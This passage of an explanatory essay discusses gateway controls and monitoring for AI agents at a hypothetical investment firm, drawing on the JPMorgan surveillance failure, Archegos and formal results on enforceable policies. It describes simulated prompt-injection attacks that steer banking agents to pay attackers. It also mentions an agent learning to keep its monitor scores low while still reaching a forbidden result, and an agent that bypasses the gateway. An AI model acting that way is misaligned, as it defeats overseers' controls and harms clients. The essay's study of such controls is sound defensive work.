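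*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) offers a way to report these differences openly. The same act of publishing data may appear as a typed command in one system, a tool call in another and a status change on a supplier's platform in a third, so Wang records how firmly the controls attach to each system. The attachment is strong where the controls sit directly in the agent's path, moderate where they attach at an interface between systems, selective where a supplier's platform forwards some events, and weak where the firm learns of an action only after it has happened.

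Each action also carries a label for whether anyone could have stopped it:

- the firm's own controls could pause it before it took effect
- another company's controls made the decision
- the system carried it out without a firm check beforehand
- the firm only observed it afterwards

Wang tested the method on 96 recorded runs, made by replaying 24 scenarios on four kinds of system. In every run, it assigned the correct treatment, such as allowing an action, blocking it or asking for approval. But the systems should have produced records at each stage of an action, and only 51.6% of those records were available. Wang deliberately included systems with weak connections, so this figure doesn't estimate coverage at a typical firm. He also built the system he tested and has not published the scenarios. Still, the test shows that controls can classify every action correctly while about half of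 the supporting records are missing.

Suppose the example firm's gateway could have stopped 46,000 of the day's transfers, a supplier's controls handled 3,000, and the firm received only reports of the remaining 1,000. The firm would have a record of every transfer, but its gateway's coverage would be 92%.

### JPMorgan's missing orders

Banks monitor orders for signs of market abuse such as spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders he intends to cancel. In about 2014, J.P. Morgan Securities, part of JPMorganChase, began monitoring futures trading with an outside supplier's software. Some of the software's data came directly from exchanges. The bank set up some data feeds incorrectly, and much of the data never reached the software.

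*Order Instituting Proceedings* (2024), from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, reports that the bank failed to monitor billions of order messages, more than 99% of the total, on one US exchange between 2014 and 2021. The bank said most came from three algorithmic trading firms that it sponsored, meaning they were clients that used its access to send their own orders to the exchange.

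The bank had a test that could have revealed the problem. Every quarter it reconciled some of its order and trade data to check that the monitoring software had received everything. It left out the feeds that came directly from exchanges because it assumed that data from a "golden source" needed no testing. That data may well have been complete when it left the exchange, but the bank never checked that it had arrived.

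When the bank settled an earlier case over spoofing and failures of supervision in September 2020, it told the CFTC that its systems now monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. Commissioner Johnson wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action* (2024) that these advertised improvements had failed. The bank has said that in 2020 it didn't know about the gaps. Counting exchanges would not have revealed them, since an exchange can be on the list while almost none of its orders reach the software.

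The bank found the gap by chance in June 2021, when it was connecting a new exchange and noticed that its existing monitoring wasn't working properly. A worldwide review then found gaps of varying size on at least 30 trading venues. The bank told the CFTC in 2021 and says it had fixed all the gaps by 2023.

In March 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2024), which supervises national banks, fined JPMorgan $250m for inadequate monitoring, and the Federal Reserve Board (2024) fined it about $98.2m. In May the CFTC added a $200m penalty but credited $100m of the other fines against it, so the bank paid about $448m in all. The Federal Reserve found that the monitoring had operated "without adequate data oversight and reconciliation processes", according to BankersOnline's *Fed fines JPMorgan Chase & Co. $98.2M for inadequate monitoring* (2024). The OCC also criticised the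 bank's governance of the venues on which it traded, according to BankersOnline's *OCC fines JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A. for inadequate monitoring*.

The remedies dealt with both problems. The CFTC required an independent consultant to assess whether the bank had a complete inventory of its trading venues and automated checks that all the data was arriving. The bank also had to seek the OCC's non-objection before adding venues. In announcing its penalty, the CFTC urged other firms to test that their monitoring systems receive complete data from exchanges (CFTC, 2024). Johnson added that relying on a supplier is no defence. The Federal Reserve ended its order in December 2025 (Price, 2025, *Fed Terminates 3 Actions Against Credit Suisse, JPMorgan*), and the OCC ended its own in March 2026 (*Order Terminating the Consent Order*, 2026).

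JPMorgan said in February 2024 that its nearly complete review of the missing data had found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market, according to Banking Dive. That may be right, but the bank could not have known it while the data was missing. The software raised no alerts about orders it never received, so the lack of alerts was not evidence of good behaviour.

In this case, a large bank's monitoring missed almost all the orders on one exchange for about seven years, even though the bank had a reconciliation process and recent attention from its regulator. That is a serious warning for a firm that relies on a gateway, although the monitoring took place after the event and nobody blamed AI agents for the failure.

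### Twelve extra transfers

The example firm can run the test that JPMorgan left out by comparing its gateway's log with the custodian's ledger. At the end of the day, the log contains 50,000 approved transfers and the ledger contains 50,012.

The firm should start by matching the individual transfers, because the totals can hide a larger problem. If *K* is the set of transfers on the ledger and *L* the set in the log, then

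|*K*| − |*L*| = (number in *K* but not in *L*) − (number in *L* but not in *K*).

A difference of 12 could mean 12 unlogged transfers, or 42 unlogged transfers offset by 30 that the gateway approved but the custodian never carried out. The firm can tell these apart if the gateway attaches a unique reference to each approved transfer and the custodian records it in the ledger.

Suppose that all 50,000 references match and exactly 12 entries are left over. An employee investigates and finds the following:

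- Five are fees and interest that the custodian entered itself.
- Three are transfers that the gateway approved just before midnight and logged under the previous day.
- Two are payments that staff made by hand.
- One is a duplicate. The custodian's reply to an approved transfer got lost, so the software sent the instruction again and the custodian paid twice.
- One came from the departed analyst's cash agent.

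Ten of the 12 don't undermine the claim, provided that the firm can show, for example, that a person made the two manual payments. The other two, the duplicate and the cash agent's transfer, should have gone through the gateway and didn't. The firm's agents and software made 50,002 transfers that day and the gateway checked 50,000 of them, or 99.996%, so the firm can't say that it checked every one. It can test the two missed transfers against the controls now, but it also needs to cancel the analyst's login and find out what else the agent has done since he left.

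The firm shouldn't treat the ledger as authoritative either. For each account, the opening balance plus the day's entries should equal the closing balance. If the two don't match, entries are missing. This check won't reveal an account at another bank that the firm forgot to include. To find such accounts, the firm needs an inventory of accounts, which it can test by asking the banks it deals with to list every account they hold for the firm or its clients.

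Even if every entry matched and the log described each transfer truthfully, the test would cover only decisions that leave an entry on a custodian's ledger. An agent might enter a derivative contract that costs nothing at the start but could lose the client £2m. No cash or securities move at the start, so the contract leaves no entry then. Orders that an agent cancels before they trade leave no entry either, and spoofing consists of such orders. For these decisions, the firm has to compare its log with other outside records, such as counterparties' confirmations and exchanges' order records.

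No outsider keeps a record of the 47,600 reviews that ended without a transfer, but the firm can use its schedule to check whether any are missing. If 57,600 results are due in a day and only 57,590 arrive, ten reviews failed or went unrecorded. But the schedule includes only agents the firm knows about. If the analyst's agent looked at an account every hour and usually left the cash where it was, the firm would have no record of those decisions and no reason to suspect any were missing.

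## Which controls can be checked before an action takes effect?

Suppose the example firm cancels the analyst's login, stops the duplicate payments and brings its coverage to 100%, so that every transfer reaches the gateway. The gateway can still stop a transfer that would break a control only if it can detect the violation before the money leaves. Checking C2 takes one comparison, but it isn't obvious what the gateway should compare to check C5.

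### A control as a function

A gateway needs each control in the form of a function,

*c(a, h, s)* = allow or refuse,

where *a* is the proposed action, *h* is the history of actions so far and *s* is the state of the firm, such as its balances, approved lists and clients' mandates. C2 uses only *a*, because the instruction contains the amount. C1 also uses *s*, since the gateway has to look up the client's approved list.

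A control that uses the history of past transfers can catch some plans that a check on single transfers misses. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a payments assistant that may not send any one recipient more than a fixed sum in a day. The gateway keeps a running total for each recipient and refuses any payment that would take the total over the cap. If the example firm set this cap at £1m, an agent that split a £1.8m payment in half to satisfy C2 could send only one half that day, though it could still send the other after midnight. The test is as exact as C2, provided that the gateway has a reliable clock to determine when the day ends.

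### Scores instead of yes or no

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a more general function:

*π*(agent, path, next action, shared state) = a number from 0 to 1.

Each policy check returns the probability that an agent's next action would violate a particular policy. The check can use the path, which is everything the agent has done so far on its task, and the shared state, which holds facts about all the firm's agents, such as which of them have read confidential data. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1.

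The path and the shared state matter because some violations arise only from a combination of steps. Reading a client database or sending an email may be harmless on its own, but an agent that reads the database and then sends an email could be leaking the data. A score also allows for degrees. In one of the paper's examples, the score for sending data outside the firm rises with the sensitivity of the data the agent has read.

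The gateway then combines the scores from *n* policies into one:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…(1 − *π*ₙ).

If each of the example firm's five controls returned 0.02 for a transfer, *v* would be about 0.1. This is the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, but a hijacked agent might well break several controls at once. Depending on *v*, the gateway allows the action, pauses it (for a person's approval, say) or blocks it. The aim is to allow as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected number of violations within a budget.

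That is a sensible way to manage risk, but it doesn't meet the requirement that every decision stay within the controls. A firm that promises no breaches has a budget of zero, so its gateway would have to block any transfer with a score above zero.

Kaptein and his co-authors acknowledge limits to their proposal, which they present without experiments. In the software built by Kyvvu, a company that employs at least two of them, the scores currently indicate how serious a concern is. Nobody has calibrated them against actual violations, because that would take many past runs in which people had marked the violations. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't yet mean a 70% chance of a violation. An agent that could see its own scores might also learn to keep each step's score low while still reaching a forbidden result.

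Six of the paper's eight example policies return only 0 or 1, so the simpler function is enough for most controls. Kaptein and colleagues also require the same inputs to always produce the same score, so that an auditor can reproduce the gateway's decision.

### Safety and liveness

A gateway can enforce "never send more than £1m", but not "every client who asks for their money back is eventually repaid". The £1m limit is a safety property, a rule that something bad never happens. An agent that breaks the limit does so at a particular transfer, and no later action can undo the breach. Formally, a rule is a safety property if every sequence of actions that breaks it does so irreparably after finitely many actions.

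The repayment rule is a liveness property, a rule that something good eventually happens. Any finite sequence of actions can continue in a way that satisfies the rule. If a client has waited a year, or even ten, for £50,000, the firm could still pay tomorrow, so nobody can yet say that it has broken the rule.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a system and halt it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can't see the future, so it must decide from the steps so far. If those steps already break the rule, it must halt the system at once, even if later steps might have repaired the damage, because the system could stop at any moment and leave the breach in place. It must also reject a forbidden sequence within a finite number of steps. Every sequence the monitor forbids must therefore have a finite beginning that no later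 steps can make acceptable, which makes the rule a safety property.

Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. Similarly, the example firm's gateway could refuse every other transfer until a client gets her £50,000, but that wouldn't send her the money.

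The firm could add a deadline, such as repayment within five business days. This turns the rule into a safety property, because the breach becomes definite when the fifth day ends. But the gateway still can't enforce it because, as Schneider recognised, it can't stop time. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues formally distinguished actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. The monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can always prevent the step that completes a breach. The gateway can't prevent changes in market prices either, so a client can go over C3's exposure limit without any transfer for the gateway to refuse. The gateway can still warn staff on the fourth day that a repayment is due.

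Other rules concern more than one possible sequence of events. Suppose an agent must not use what it knows about one client's orders when it trades for another. Whether the agent used that information depends on what it would have done without it, but the monitor observes only what the agent did. Schneider points out that monitors handle such rules by enforcing stricter ones. For instance, the gateway could block any agent that has read one client's orders from trading the same shares for anyone else. If the stricter rule holds, so does the original, but the gateway will refuse many harmless trades.

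### Monitors that can hold or change actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress or insert actions as well as halt a program. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while the program carries on as if they had happened, then release them once the whole series is acceptable.

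Suppose the example firm requires an agent that sells a client's bond to buy a replacement. The agent does not meet this requirement until it makes the purchase, so a monitor that can only halt the agent would have to refuse every sale. An edit automaton can hold the sale until the agent submits the purchase and then release both. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) applies the same model to approvals for agents that connect to software tools through a common standard. Its monitor inserts a request for the user's confirmation before a high-risk operation, even if the agent tries to approve the operation itself.

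A monitor can't hold back an action if the agent needs an outside response to it before continuing. For example, if the agent has to know what the old bond sold for before deciding how much of the new one to buy, the sale must reach the market first. Delay can also change the action, because the price may move while the gateway holds the order. Ray makes a related point about the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton could enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gateway can't once it has released an irreversible payment.

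Even edit automata can't generally enforce the repayment rule. Ligatti and colleagues consider a similar rule, that a program eventually closes everything it opens. The monitor holds the program's actions until every opened item has been closed, so if the program always opens a new item before closing the last one, the monitor never releases them. The example firm has 400 clients, so it may likewise always have one waiting for money. If the gateway held the firm's credentials, it could send repayments itself, but only when the account contained enough money and the bank accepted the instruction.

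### Four of the firm's controls

C3 raises a separate problem because many decisions count against the same limit. The table lists what the gateway would need for the other four controls.

| Control | Facts needed | Known before the transfer? | Exact answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: approved destination | The destination and the client's current approved list | Yes, if the gateway reads the current list | Yes |
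| C2: £1m limit | The amount, and an exchange rate for foreign currency | Yes | Yes, once the firm has chosen which rate to use |
| C4: client assets never meet the firm's debts | Who owns the money and whose debt it will pay | The owner, yes; the purpose, often not | Only if the firm enforces a stricter rule |
| C5: suits the client's mandate | The client's aims and finances, the whole portfolio, recent trades and future costs | Partly | No |

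C4 can't always be checked exactly from the payment instruction, because it depends on what the payment is for. A payment of £40,000 from a client's account to a law firm might settle the client's bill or the example firm's own, and the two instructions could be identical. The example firm can make an exact check possible by banning agents from paying any of its own creditors out of client accounts. This stricter rule prevents breaches of C4 as long as the firm's list of creditors is complete. It also blocks payment of the client's genuine bill from the same law firm, so a person would have to approve that payment.

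US regulators already separate checks in a similar way. Under the Market Access Rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), brokers must block orders that fail any requirement that applies before they enter the market. Their surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades. *A Return to Modesty* (2010), a note on the rule by the law firm WilmerHale, lists trading halts among the pre-trade requirements and monitoring for manipulation among the post-trade ones. Manipulation often depends on the pattern and purpose of several trades, which a check on one order can't establish.

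*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI agents. It applies hard limits before or during an action and softer ones during or after it, and it sends some decisions to a person in time to prevent an irreversible result. C1 and C2 should clearly be checked before the action. The firm would like to check C5 then too, because a client may not be able to recover the cost of an unsuitable trade.

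### What the gateway checks instead of C5

The FCA's *COBS 9A Suitability* chapter, which applies when a UK firm manages a client's portfolio, illustrates how much C5 has to cover. The firm needs to know the client's objectives, ability to bear losses, and knowledge and experience. A trade can be unsuitable because of the portfolio it would produce, and a series of trades can be unsuitable because they are too frequent, even if each would be suitable alone. If the firm switches a retail client from one investment to another, it must be reasonably able to demonstrate that the benefits exceed the costs.

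The firm could ask a second AI model to judge each transfer against the client's mandate. Ray describes such a judge by two error rates, the share of violations it misses and the share of acceptable actions it blocks. If 500 of the day's 50,000 transfers violate the mandate, a judge that misses 5% of violations and blocks 10% of acceptable transfers would let 25 violations through and block 4,950 acceptable transfers. To have a 95% chance of catching all 500 violations, it could miss only about one in 10,000, assuming its errors are independent. Making the judge stricter so that it misses fewer violations also makes it block more acceptable transfers. When Ray calibrated 23 AI judges to miss at most 5% of violations, all of them blocked every action, although he had only 35 violations to calibrate them with.

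The firm can instead use a measurable stand-in, a test that uses facts the gateway already has and always gives a definite answer. For example, a retired client with £2m has a mandate to preserve her capital and provide a steady income. In place of C5, the firm has the gateway check that she will hold only assets on a list of low-risk investments and that no holding will exceed 25% of her portfolio.

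She has £200,000 in a bond fund on the list. A second fund on the list yields half a percentage point more, and switching costs £200. Over a year the switch would bring in an extra £1,000, so the agent sells the first fund and buys the second. Both transfers pass. The next day the first fund yields half a point more, so the agent switches back, and it keeps switching daily for all 250 trading days of the year.

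All 500 transfers pass the stand-in check, and each switch looks worthwhile at the time. But the client has paid 250 × £200 = £50,000 to earn at most £1,000 in extra income. She is at least £49,000 worse off, which is about 2.5% of the capital that her mandate required the firm to preserve.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found a similar gap in simulated banking tasks. Their software turns written policies into exact rules. Here, the rule let an agent pay only people whom the user had named or the account had paid before, as a stand-in for something like "pay only the people the user wants to pay". In 288 simulated attacks, hidden instructions told the agent to do things such as send money to an attacker. The rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in eight cases it allowed the agent to send the money to somebody else whom the account had paid before. It also refused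 a genuine bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill.

A firm can't rule out such gaps by comparing the two versions of a rule more carefully. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a written policy and its formal version should lead to the same decision in every situation the system can reach, but that nobody can check this directly because ordinary language is ambiguous. If the formal test misses a class of harmful actions, the system becomes, in Besanson's words, "auditable against the wrong specification". An auditor could rerun the test on all 500 of the retired client's transfers, see every one pass, and find nothing wrong with the gateway.

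*TellOnce* (2026), which concerns rules for AI coding agents, sets a stricter standard for stand-ins. A check must keep the original rule's meaning, scope and exceptions, even if a different requirement would be easier to verify. If a rule is clear but has no reliable check, the agent receives it as guidance, with no automatic check. By that standard, the example firm could use its two-part test to limit risk but couldn't report the results as compliance with C5.

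### Testing and revising the stand-in

The firm might reply that a stand-in test doesn't have to be right the first time, because the firm can compare the test's results with what happens to clients and revise it. A review at the end of June, after 125 switches, would show the retired client had paid £25,000 in costs. The firm could then limit agents to one switch per holding every 12 months. This exact rule, based on the history of switches, would cap her yearly cost on that holding at £200. It would also stop an agent from leaving a fund that got into trouble a month after the purchase, so a person would need to be able to approve exceptions.

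Firms can do some of this testing before a rule takes effect. Yu and colleagues test their rules on recordings of earlier agent runs to find rules that would block legitimate work. One rule would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in runs where the agent had completed its task properly. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy in a mode that records its results without blocking anything.

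The reply is partly right, since a firm that keeps testing its stand-in will probably harm far fewer clients than one that writes it and leaves it alone. But even a long record of good results wouldn't prove that every transfer suited the client's mandate. A trade's outcome is weak evidence of whether it was suitable, because a reckless bet can pay off.

Reviewers also tend to find the harms they look for, and some problems, unlike high costs, may not appear on a statement. Suppose the retired client tells an employee that she will need £400,000 for a house in the spring, and the employee forgets to record it. An agent then puts the money into a low-risk fund that requires six months' notice for withdrawals. The fund is on the list and makes up 20% of her portfolio, so the gateway allows the transfer. FCA rules generally let a firm rely on what a client has told it unless it knows, or ought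 to know, that the information is clearly out of date. Here someone at the firm knew about the house, but the gateway had no access to that information.

Past results may be an even weaker guide if the agent keeps looking for higher returns within whatever the test allows. The limit on switching would stop one costly pattern, but the agent might find another that nobody has reviewed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems that monitor running agents offer guarantees only one or a few steps ahead. It also finds that no current system can reliably ensure, at scale, that a task made up of safe actions is itself safe.

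Revising the test can also change the firm's view of past transfers. If it applies the new limit to the transfers from January to June, 124 of the client's 125 switches fail, although every one passed the test in use at the time. The firm could truthfully have told her in June that its agents had followed that test. But if it told her that every transfer had suited her mandate, it was wrong, even though the gateway's log appeared to support that claim.

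## Client exposures and limits shared by many decisions

C2 applies to each transfer separately, but C3 caps a total that includes every transfer to the same counterparty, whichever agent sends it. One agent's purchase can satisfy C3, and a second later another agent's purchase or a price rise can take the same client over the limit.

### Calculating an exposure

Suppose one of the example firm's clients deals with a single bank in several ways. She has £1.6m on deposit there and owns £2.5m of bonds that the bank issued. She also has two swaps with the bank, contracts whose value rises and falls with the market. The first is worth £1.1m to her. On the second, she would owe the bank £0.3m if it ended today. The bank has given her £0.3m of government bonds as collateral for the swaps, which she could keep if it failed. In millions of pounds, her exposure is

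deposit + bonds + max(0, swaps − collateral) = 1.6 + 2.5 + max(0, (1.1 − 0.3) − 0.3) = 4.6.

The firm can confirm the deposit and the number of bonds from a statement, but the other inputs are partly estimates. The latest price for a bond may be days old if it rarely trades. The swaps' values usually come from a model, and the collateral is worth only what it would fetch in a sale, perhaps during a crisis. Setting one swap against the other, known as netting, is valid only if a court would enforce the netting agreement after the bank failed. If the court refused, she could lose the full £1.1m on the first swap and still owe £0.3m on the second, so her exposure would be £4.9m.

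The firm must also decide which companies to count as one counterparty. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the minutes of the committee that watches for threats to the UK financial system, warns that some AI companies now finance others in the sector. Such circular arrangements make it harder to tell who ultimately bears the risk. A client with £3m in each of two such companies would satisfy C3, even if the failure of one would cause the other to fail.

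### Two transfers at once

The client's exposure to the bank is £4.6m when two agents each propose to deposit another £0.3m there. The gateway checks both proposals at the same time. Each check gives an exposure of £4.9m, so both deposits go ahead and the exposure reaches £5.2m. The arithmetic in each check is correct, but each leaves out the other deposit.

More careful agents wouldn't solve this. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that an agent can guarantee a valid action only if some action is valid in every situation consistent with what it can observe. An agent that observes £4.6m may deposit up to £0.4m if no other agent is acting, but only £0.1m if another agent's £0.3m is already on its way. The agent can't tell these situations apart, so it can safely deposit at most £0.1m.

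Showing agents the current total may not help much either. Heng reports a test in which a team of three agents was allowed 20 commands in total. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs when the agents couldn't see the live count, and in four out of five when they could. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command, the team never exceeded the limit. The test was small and limited commands, not money, but the result suggests that the firm should enforce the limit in the gateway rather than rely on agents to respect a number they can see.

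The gateway can do this by reserving room under the limit. It keeps a figure *R* for transfers that it has approved but that haven't yet reached the client's balances. If *E* is her current exposure, it allows a new transfer of *x* only if

*E* + *R* + *x* ≤ £5m.

The first deposit passes at 4.6 + 0 + 0.3 = 4.9, and *R* becomes £0.3m. The second fails at 4.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 5.2. The gateway must compare the figures and update *R* in one indivisible step, because otherwise two checks could both read *R* while it was still zero. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) uses a similar monitor for agents that plan different days of one trip on a shared budget. For the same reason, the gateway should count a purchase on approval, but a sale only once it has gone through.

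There is good evidence that coordinated checks can enforce simple shared budgets. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 incidents in which AI agents overran their budgets for paid AI models. In an experiment with several agents sharing a budget, the agents overspent in all 30 runs when they checked it simultaneously without a lock. Three better-coordinated versions, including one with a properly locked counter, each completed 30 runs without overspending.

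Reservations can block useful transfers, though. If the first deposit later fails, the gateway has refused the second unnecessarily. If an agent crashes before it sends the money, the reservation takes up room until it expires, and a reservation that expires too early lets the original problem return. The gateway may also have to reserve more than a purchase will cost, because it doesn't know the final price. Khan's software couldn't know in advance how long a model's answer would be, so its default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. A more exact method reserved roughly the right amount but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each request. Reserving four times the cost of a £0.1m bond purchase would use up all £0.4m of the client's room. The gateway could probably reserve much less, since a bond's price over the next minute is usually easier to predict than the length of a model's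 answer.

The firm could instead split the remaining room under the limit between the agents, giving each a quota of £0.2m. Their combined deposits would then stay within the limit without either agent checking a shared total. But neither could make its £0.3m deposit, even on a day when the other had nothing to send.

Another remedy is to process requests one at a time, though the delay depends on how much work the firm puts in the queue. The agents review each account 144 times a day. If each review took two minutes and locked out every other agent, each client's account would be locked for almost five hours a day. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that agents may run for hours or even days, which makes traditional database locks a poor fit. If only the gateway's final check is queued, and each check takes a twentieth of a second, the checks on an average client's 125 daily transfers take about six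 seconds in total.

With the shorter queue, an agent may spend two minutes on a plan and then find that another agent has used up the room left under the limit. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, argue that agents have an advantage over ordinary database programs because they can resolve a conflict by changing the plan. An agent that can't deposit £0.3m might deposit £0.1m and put the rest in another bank. That is a new decision, so the gateway has to check it from the beginning.

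### When prices move

Reservations and queues can't prevent a breach of C3 caused by a price rise alone. If another client holds £4.9m of one company's bonds and their price rises by 3%, her exposure becomes £5.047m.

The EU's rules for retail investment funds, known as UCITS, allow for this. A fund that exceeds an investment limit for reasons beyond its control must give priority to correcting the excess when it sells assets, while taking account of its investors' interests. The example firm could similarly split C3 into two rules. No agent may make a transfer that takes an exposure above £5m, and if price changes take it above £5m, an agent must start to reduce it within an hour. The firm can comply with both rules through its own actions, but the client's exposure may stay above £5m for an hour or more. She also pays to sell £47,000 of bonds, and the sale turns out to be unnecessary if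 the price falls back the next day.

The gateway can also miss a breach because it uses an old price. Suppose a client holds bonds worth £4.7m at a price from an hour ago, and an agent wants to buy another £0.2m of them. The gateway calculates an exposure of £4.9m and approves the purchase. But half an hour earlier a larger company offered to buy the issuer, and the bonds rose by 4%. The existing holding is now worth £4.888m, so the purchase takes the exposure to £5.088m, which is over the limit.

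Software can catch some out-of-date information. Heng describes a system that tracks which version of a record each agent last read and refuses an order if that record has since changed. This works only once the change is in the firm's own records, so it can catch a newly recorded deposit but not a new market price that hasn't reached the firm. The gateway could reject any price more than ten minutes old, but many company bonds don't trade every day, so it would often refuse transfers for lack of a recent price.

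### How much room to leave

The firm can allow for price moves by stopping new purchases at a ceiling below the limit. If *L* is the limit and *r* is the largest rise the firm wants to be able to absorb, then

ceiling = *L* ÷ (1 + *r*).

The ceiling has to be £5m ÷ 1.03 = £4.854m to keep exposure within £5m after a 3% rise, which leaves a safety margin of £146,000. The client with £4.9m was already above that ceiling.

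The right value for *r* depends on how volatile the bond is and how long the firm takes to respond. If prices move randomly, the typical size of a move grows with the square root of time, so

*r* = *z* × *σ* × √*t*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the bond's daily price changes, *t* is the delay in trading days and *z* depends on how sure the firm wants to be. For 99% confidence, *z* is about 2.33. The table uses a bond with a *σ* of 1% and a trading day of eight and a half hours.

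| Delay | Rise to allow for | Ceiling | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.23% | £4.989m | £11,000 |
| 1 hour | 0.80% | £4.960m | £40,000 |
| 1 trading day | 2.33% | £4.886m | £114,000 |

Recalculating exposures every five minutes instead of once a day therefore lets the firm cut the margin by about nine-tenths. The calculations take little computing time, but the firm has to pay for frequent prices, and these may not be published. The delay also includes the time needed to reduce the exposure. If the bond takes a day to sell, the firm needs the one-day margin even with live prices.

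With a 99% margin, a client who starts every hour at the one-hour ceiling would still end about one hour in 100 over the limit, or roughly once every 12 trading days. The formula also underestimates sudden jumps. The one-hour ceiling of £4.960m wouldn't have stopped the purchase after the takeover offer, because the gateway's figure was only £4.9m. A larger margin would prevent more breaches, but it would also keep clients from holding investments that C3 allows.

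### Archegos

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5bn after Archegos Capital Management, the family office of the investor Bill Hwang, defaulted in March 2021. The bank was exposed to its client, the reverse of C3, but it had to estimate its possible loss in much the same way. A committee of the bank's directors investigated with outside lawyers and published the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

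Archegos used swaps to bet on shares without owning them. The bank took initial margin, a deposit against future losses. Until 2019 this was 15–25% of a swap's value. Archegos then asked for better terms, and the bank cut the standard rate to 7.5%. The bank's analysis had found that Archegos's total margin would still be almost three times the exposure in a severe stress. But that analysis used Archegos's portfolio of May 2019, when bets on falling prices partly offset bets on rising ones. By the end of February 2020, the portfolio leaned towards rising prices by more than 35%, so the bank could no longer rely on the offset.

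The bank also set each swap's initial margin in dollars at the start and did not change it. A 7.5% margin on a $100m swap is $7.5m. If the shares doubled, the same $7.5m would be only 3.75% of the $200m position. If the bank had paid out the gains, a 10% fall would then cost $20m, far more than the margin.

One of the bank's limits applied to "potential exposure", an estimate of the most it could lose if Archegos defaulted, at 95% confidence, which excludes the worst 5% of outcomes. In November 2019, the bank's credit staff recommended more than doubling this limit, even though Archegos's assets had shrunk by 40%. Archegos then broke its limits repeatedly. The bank's systems reported the breaches, but managers never used the bank's contractual right to demand more margin when Archegos's positions grew too large. Days before the collapse, the bank returned $2.4bn of collateral, according to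 Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*.

Better calculations would therefore not have been enough. A gateway that automatically refused new swaps above the limit might have helped more, since nobody could have ignored it, but managers could still have raised the limit. An auditor who tests C3 should check whether each exposure was below the limit, and also who changed the limit and why.

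### Exposure across several firms

Archegos had positions with other banks too, and each bank could calculate only the exposure from its own contracts. The example firm has the same problem. If the client with £4.6m at risk in one bank also holds £4m of that bank's bonds through another manager, she could lose £8.6m, and neither manager's gateway would refuse anything.

The firm can ask clients what they hold elsewhere, but the answers may be out of date or false. In 2024, a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud in a case that included misleading his banks about Archegos's portfolio. Regulators can combine reports from many firms, but a firm can't look up another firm's clients. C3 should therefore cover only exposure through accounts the example firm manages, and the firm should tell clients so.

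### Many agents reacting alike

The margin formula assumes that prices move independently of what the firm's agents do. Suppose the agents all run on the same model and read the same good news about a company. An agent buys another £0.2m of the company's bonds for each of 200 clients who already hold £4.7m. Every purchase passes the £5m limit check because it brings the client's holding to only £4.9m. Together, though, the £40m of purchases could raise the price of a rarely traded bond by 3%, and each client would then hold about £5.047m. To get back to £5m, the clients would have to sell about £9.4m of bonds in total, and if the agents sold at once they might push the price down sharply.

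Agents at different firms could have the same effect without any firm being able to foresee it. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike in a crisis. The Bank has since begun simulations focused on "herding" that could worsen selloffs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In November 2026, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee added that agents could together destabilise markets even if each acted as intended.

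So far this is mostly a concern about the future. The committee found that the use of agents in systemically important functions still appears limited. It also described how some hedge funds worsened a fall in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections by cutting their borrowing. Similar reactions can therefore amplify price moves, but the committee did not attribute this to AI agents. *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, has not yet reported results but should provide more direct evidence. It will compare language-model agents with rules-based portfolio managers in a simulated market to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike.

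### What the firm can claim about exposures

If the example firm uses reservations and keeps a complete record of the inputs, it could support a statement like this: "Whenever our gateway approved a transfer, the client's exposure through us, calculated from the prices and balances we held at the time, was no more than £5m." An auditor could repeat the calculation for any transfer. The firm could also state how old the prices were and how quickly it reduced exposures that rose above the limit.

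It can't support the statement that no client's exposure exceeded £5m. The client whose bonds rose by 3% went over the limit, and others may have done so between recalculations without anyone knowing. Even a claim limited to the moment of each decision would be wrong if it referred to actual market prices, because the purchase after the takeover offer respected the limit as calculated but left the client with an exposure of £5.088m.

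## Monitoring and stopping actions in real time

A gateway can't block a price rise, and it won't block a bad trade that passes its stand-in test. In both cases, the firm depends on people or software to notice the problem and act quickly. The claim's third premise is that the check works in time and nobody can skip it. Giving the gateway sole control of credentials stops agents from going around it, but a person can still skip a check by clicking past it.

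### One transfer, step by step

Suppose an agent at the example firm wants to move £400,000 of a client's cash to a deposit at another bank at 10:00.

1. The agent submits the client, amount, destination and purpose as separate fields, with its own identifier.
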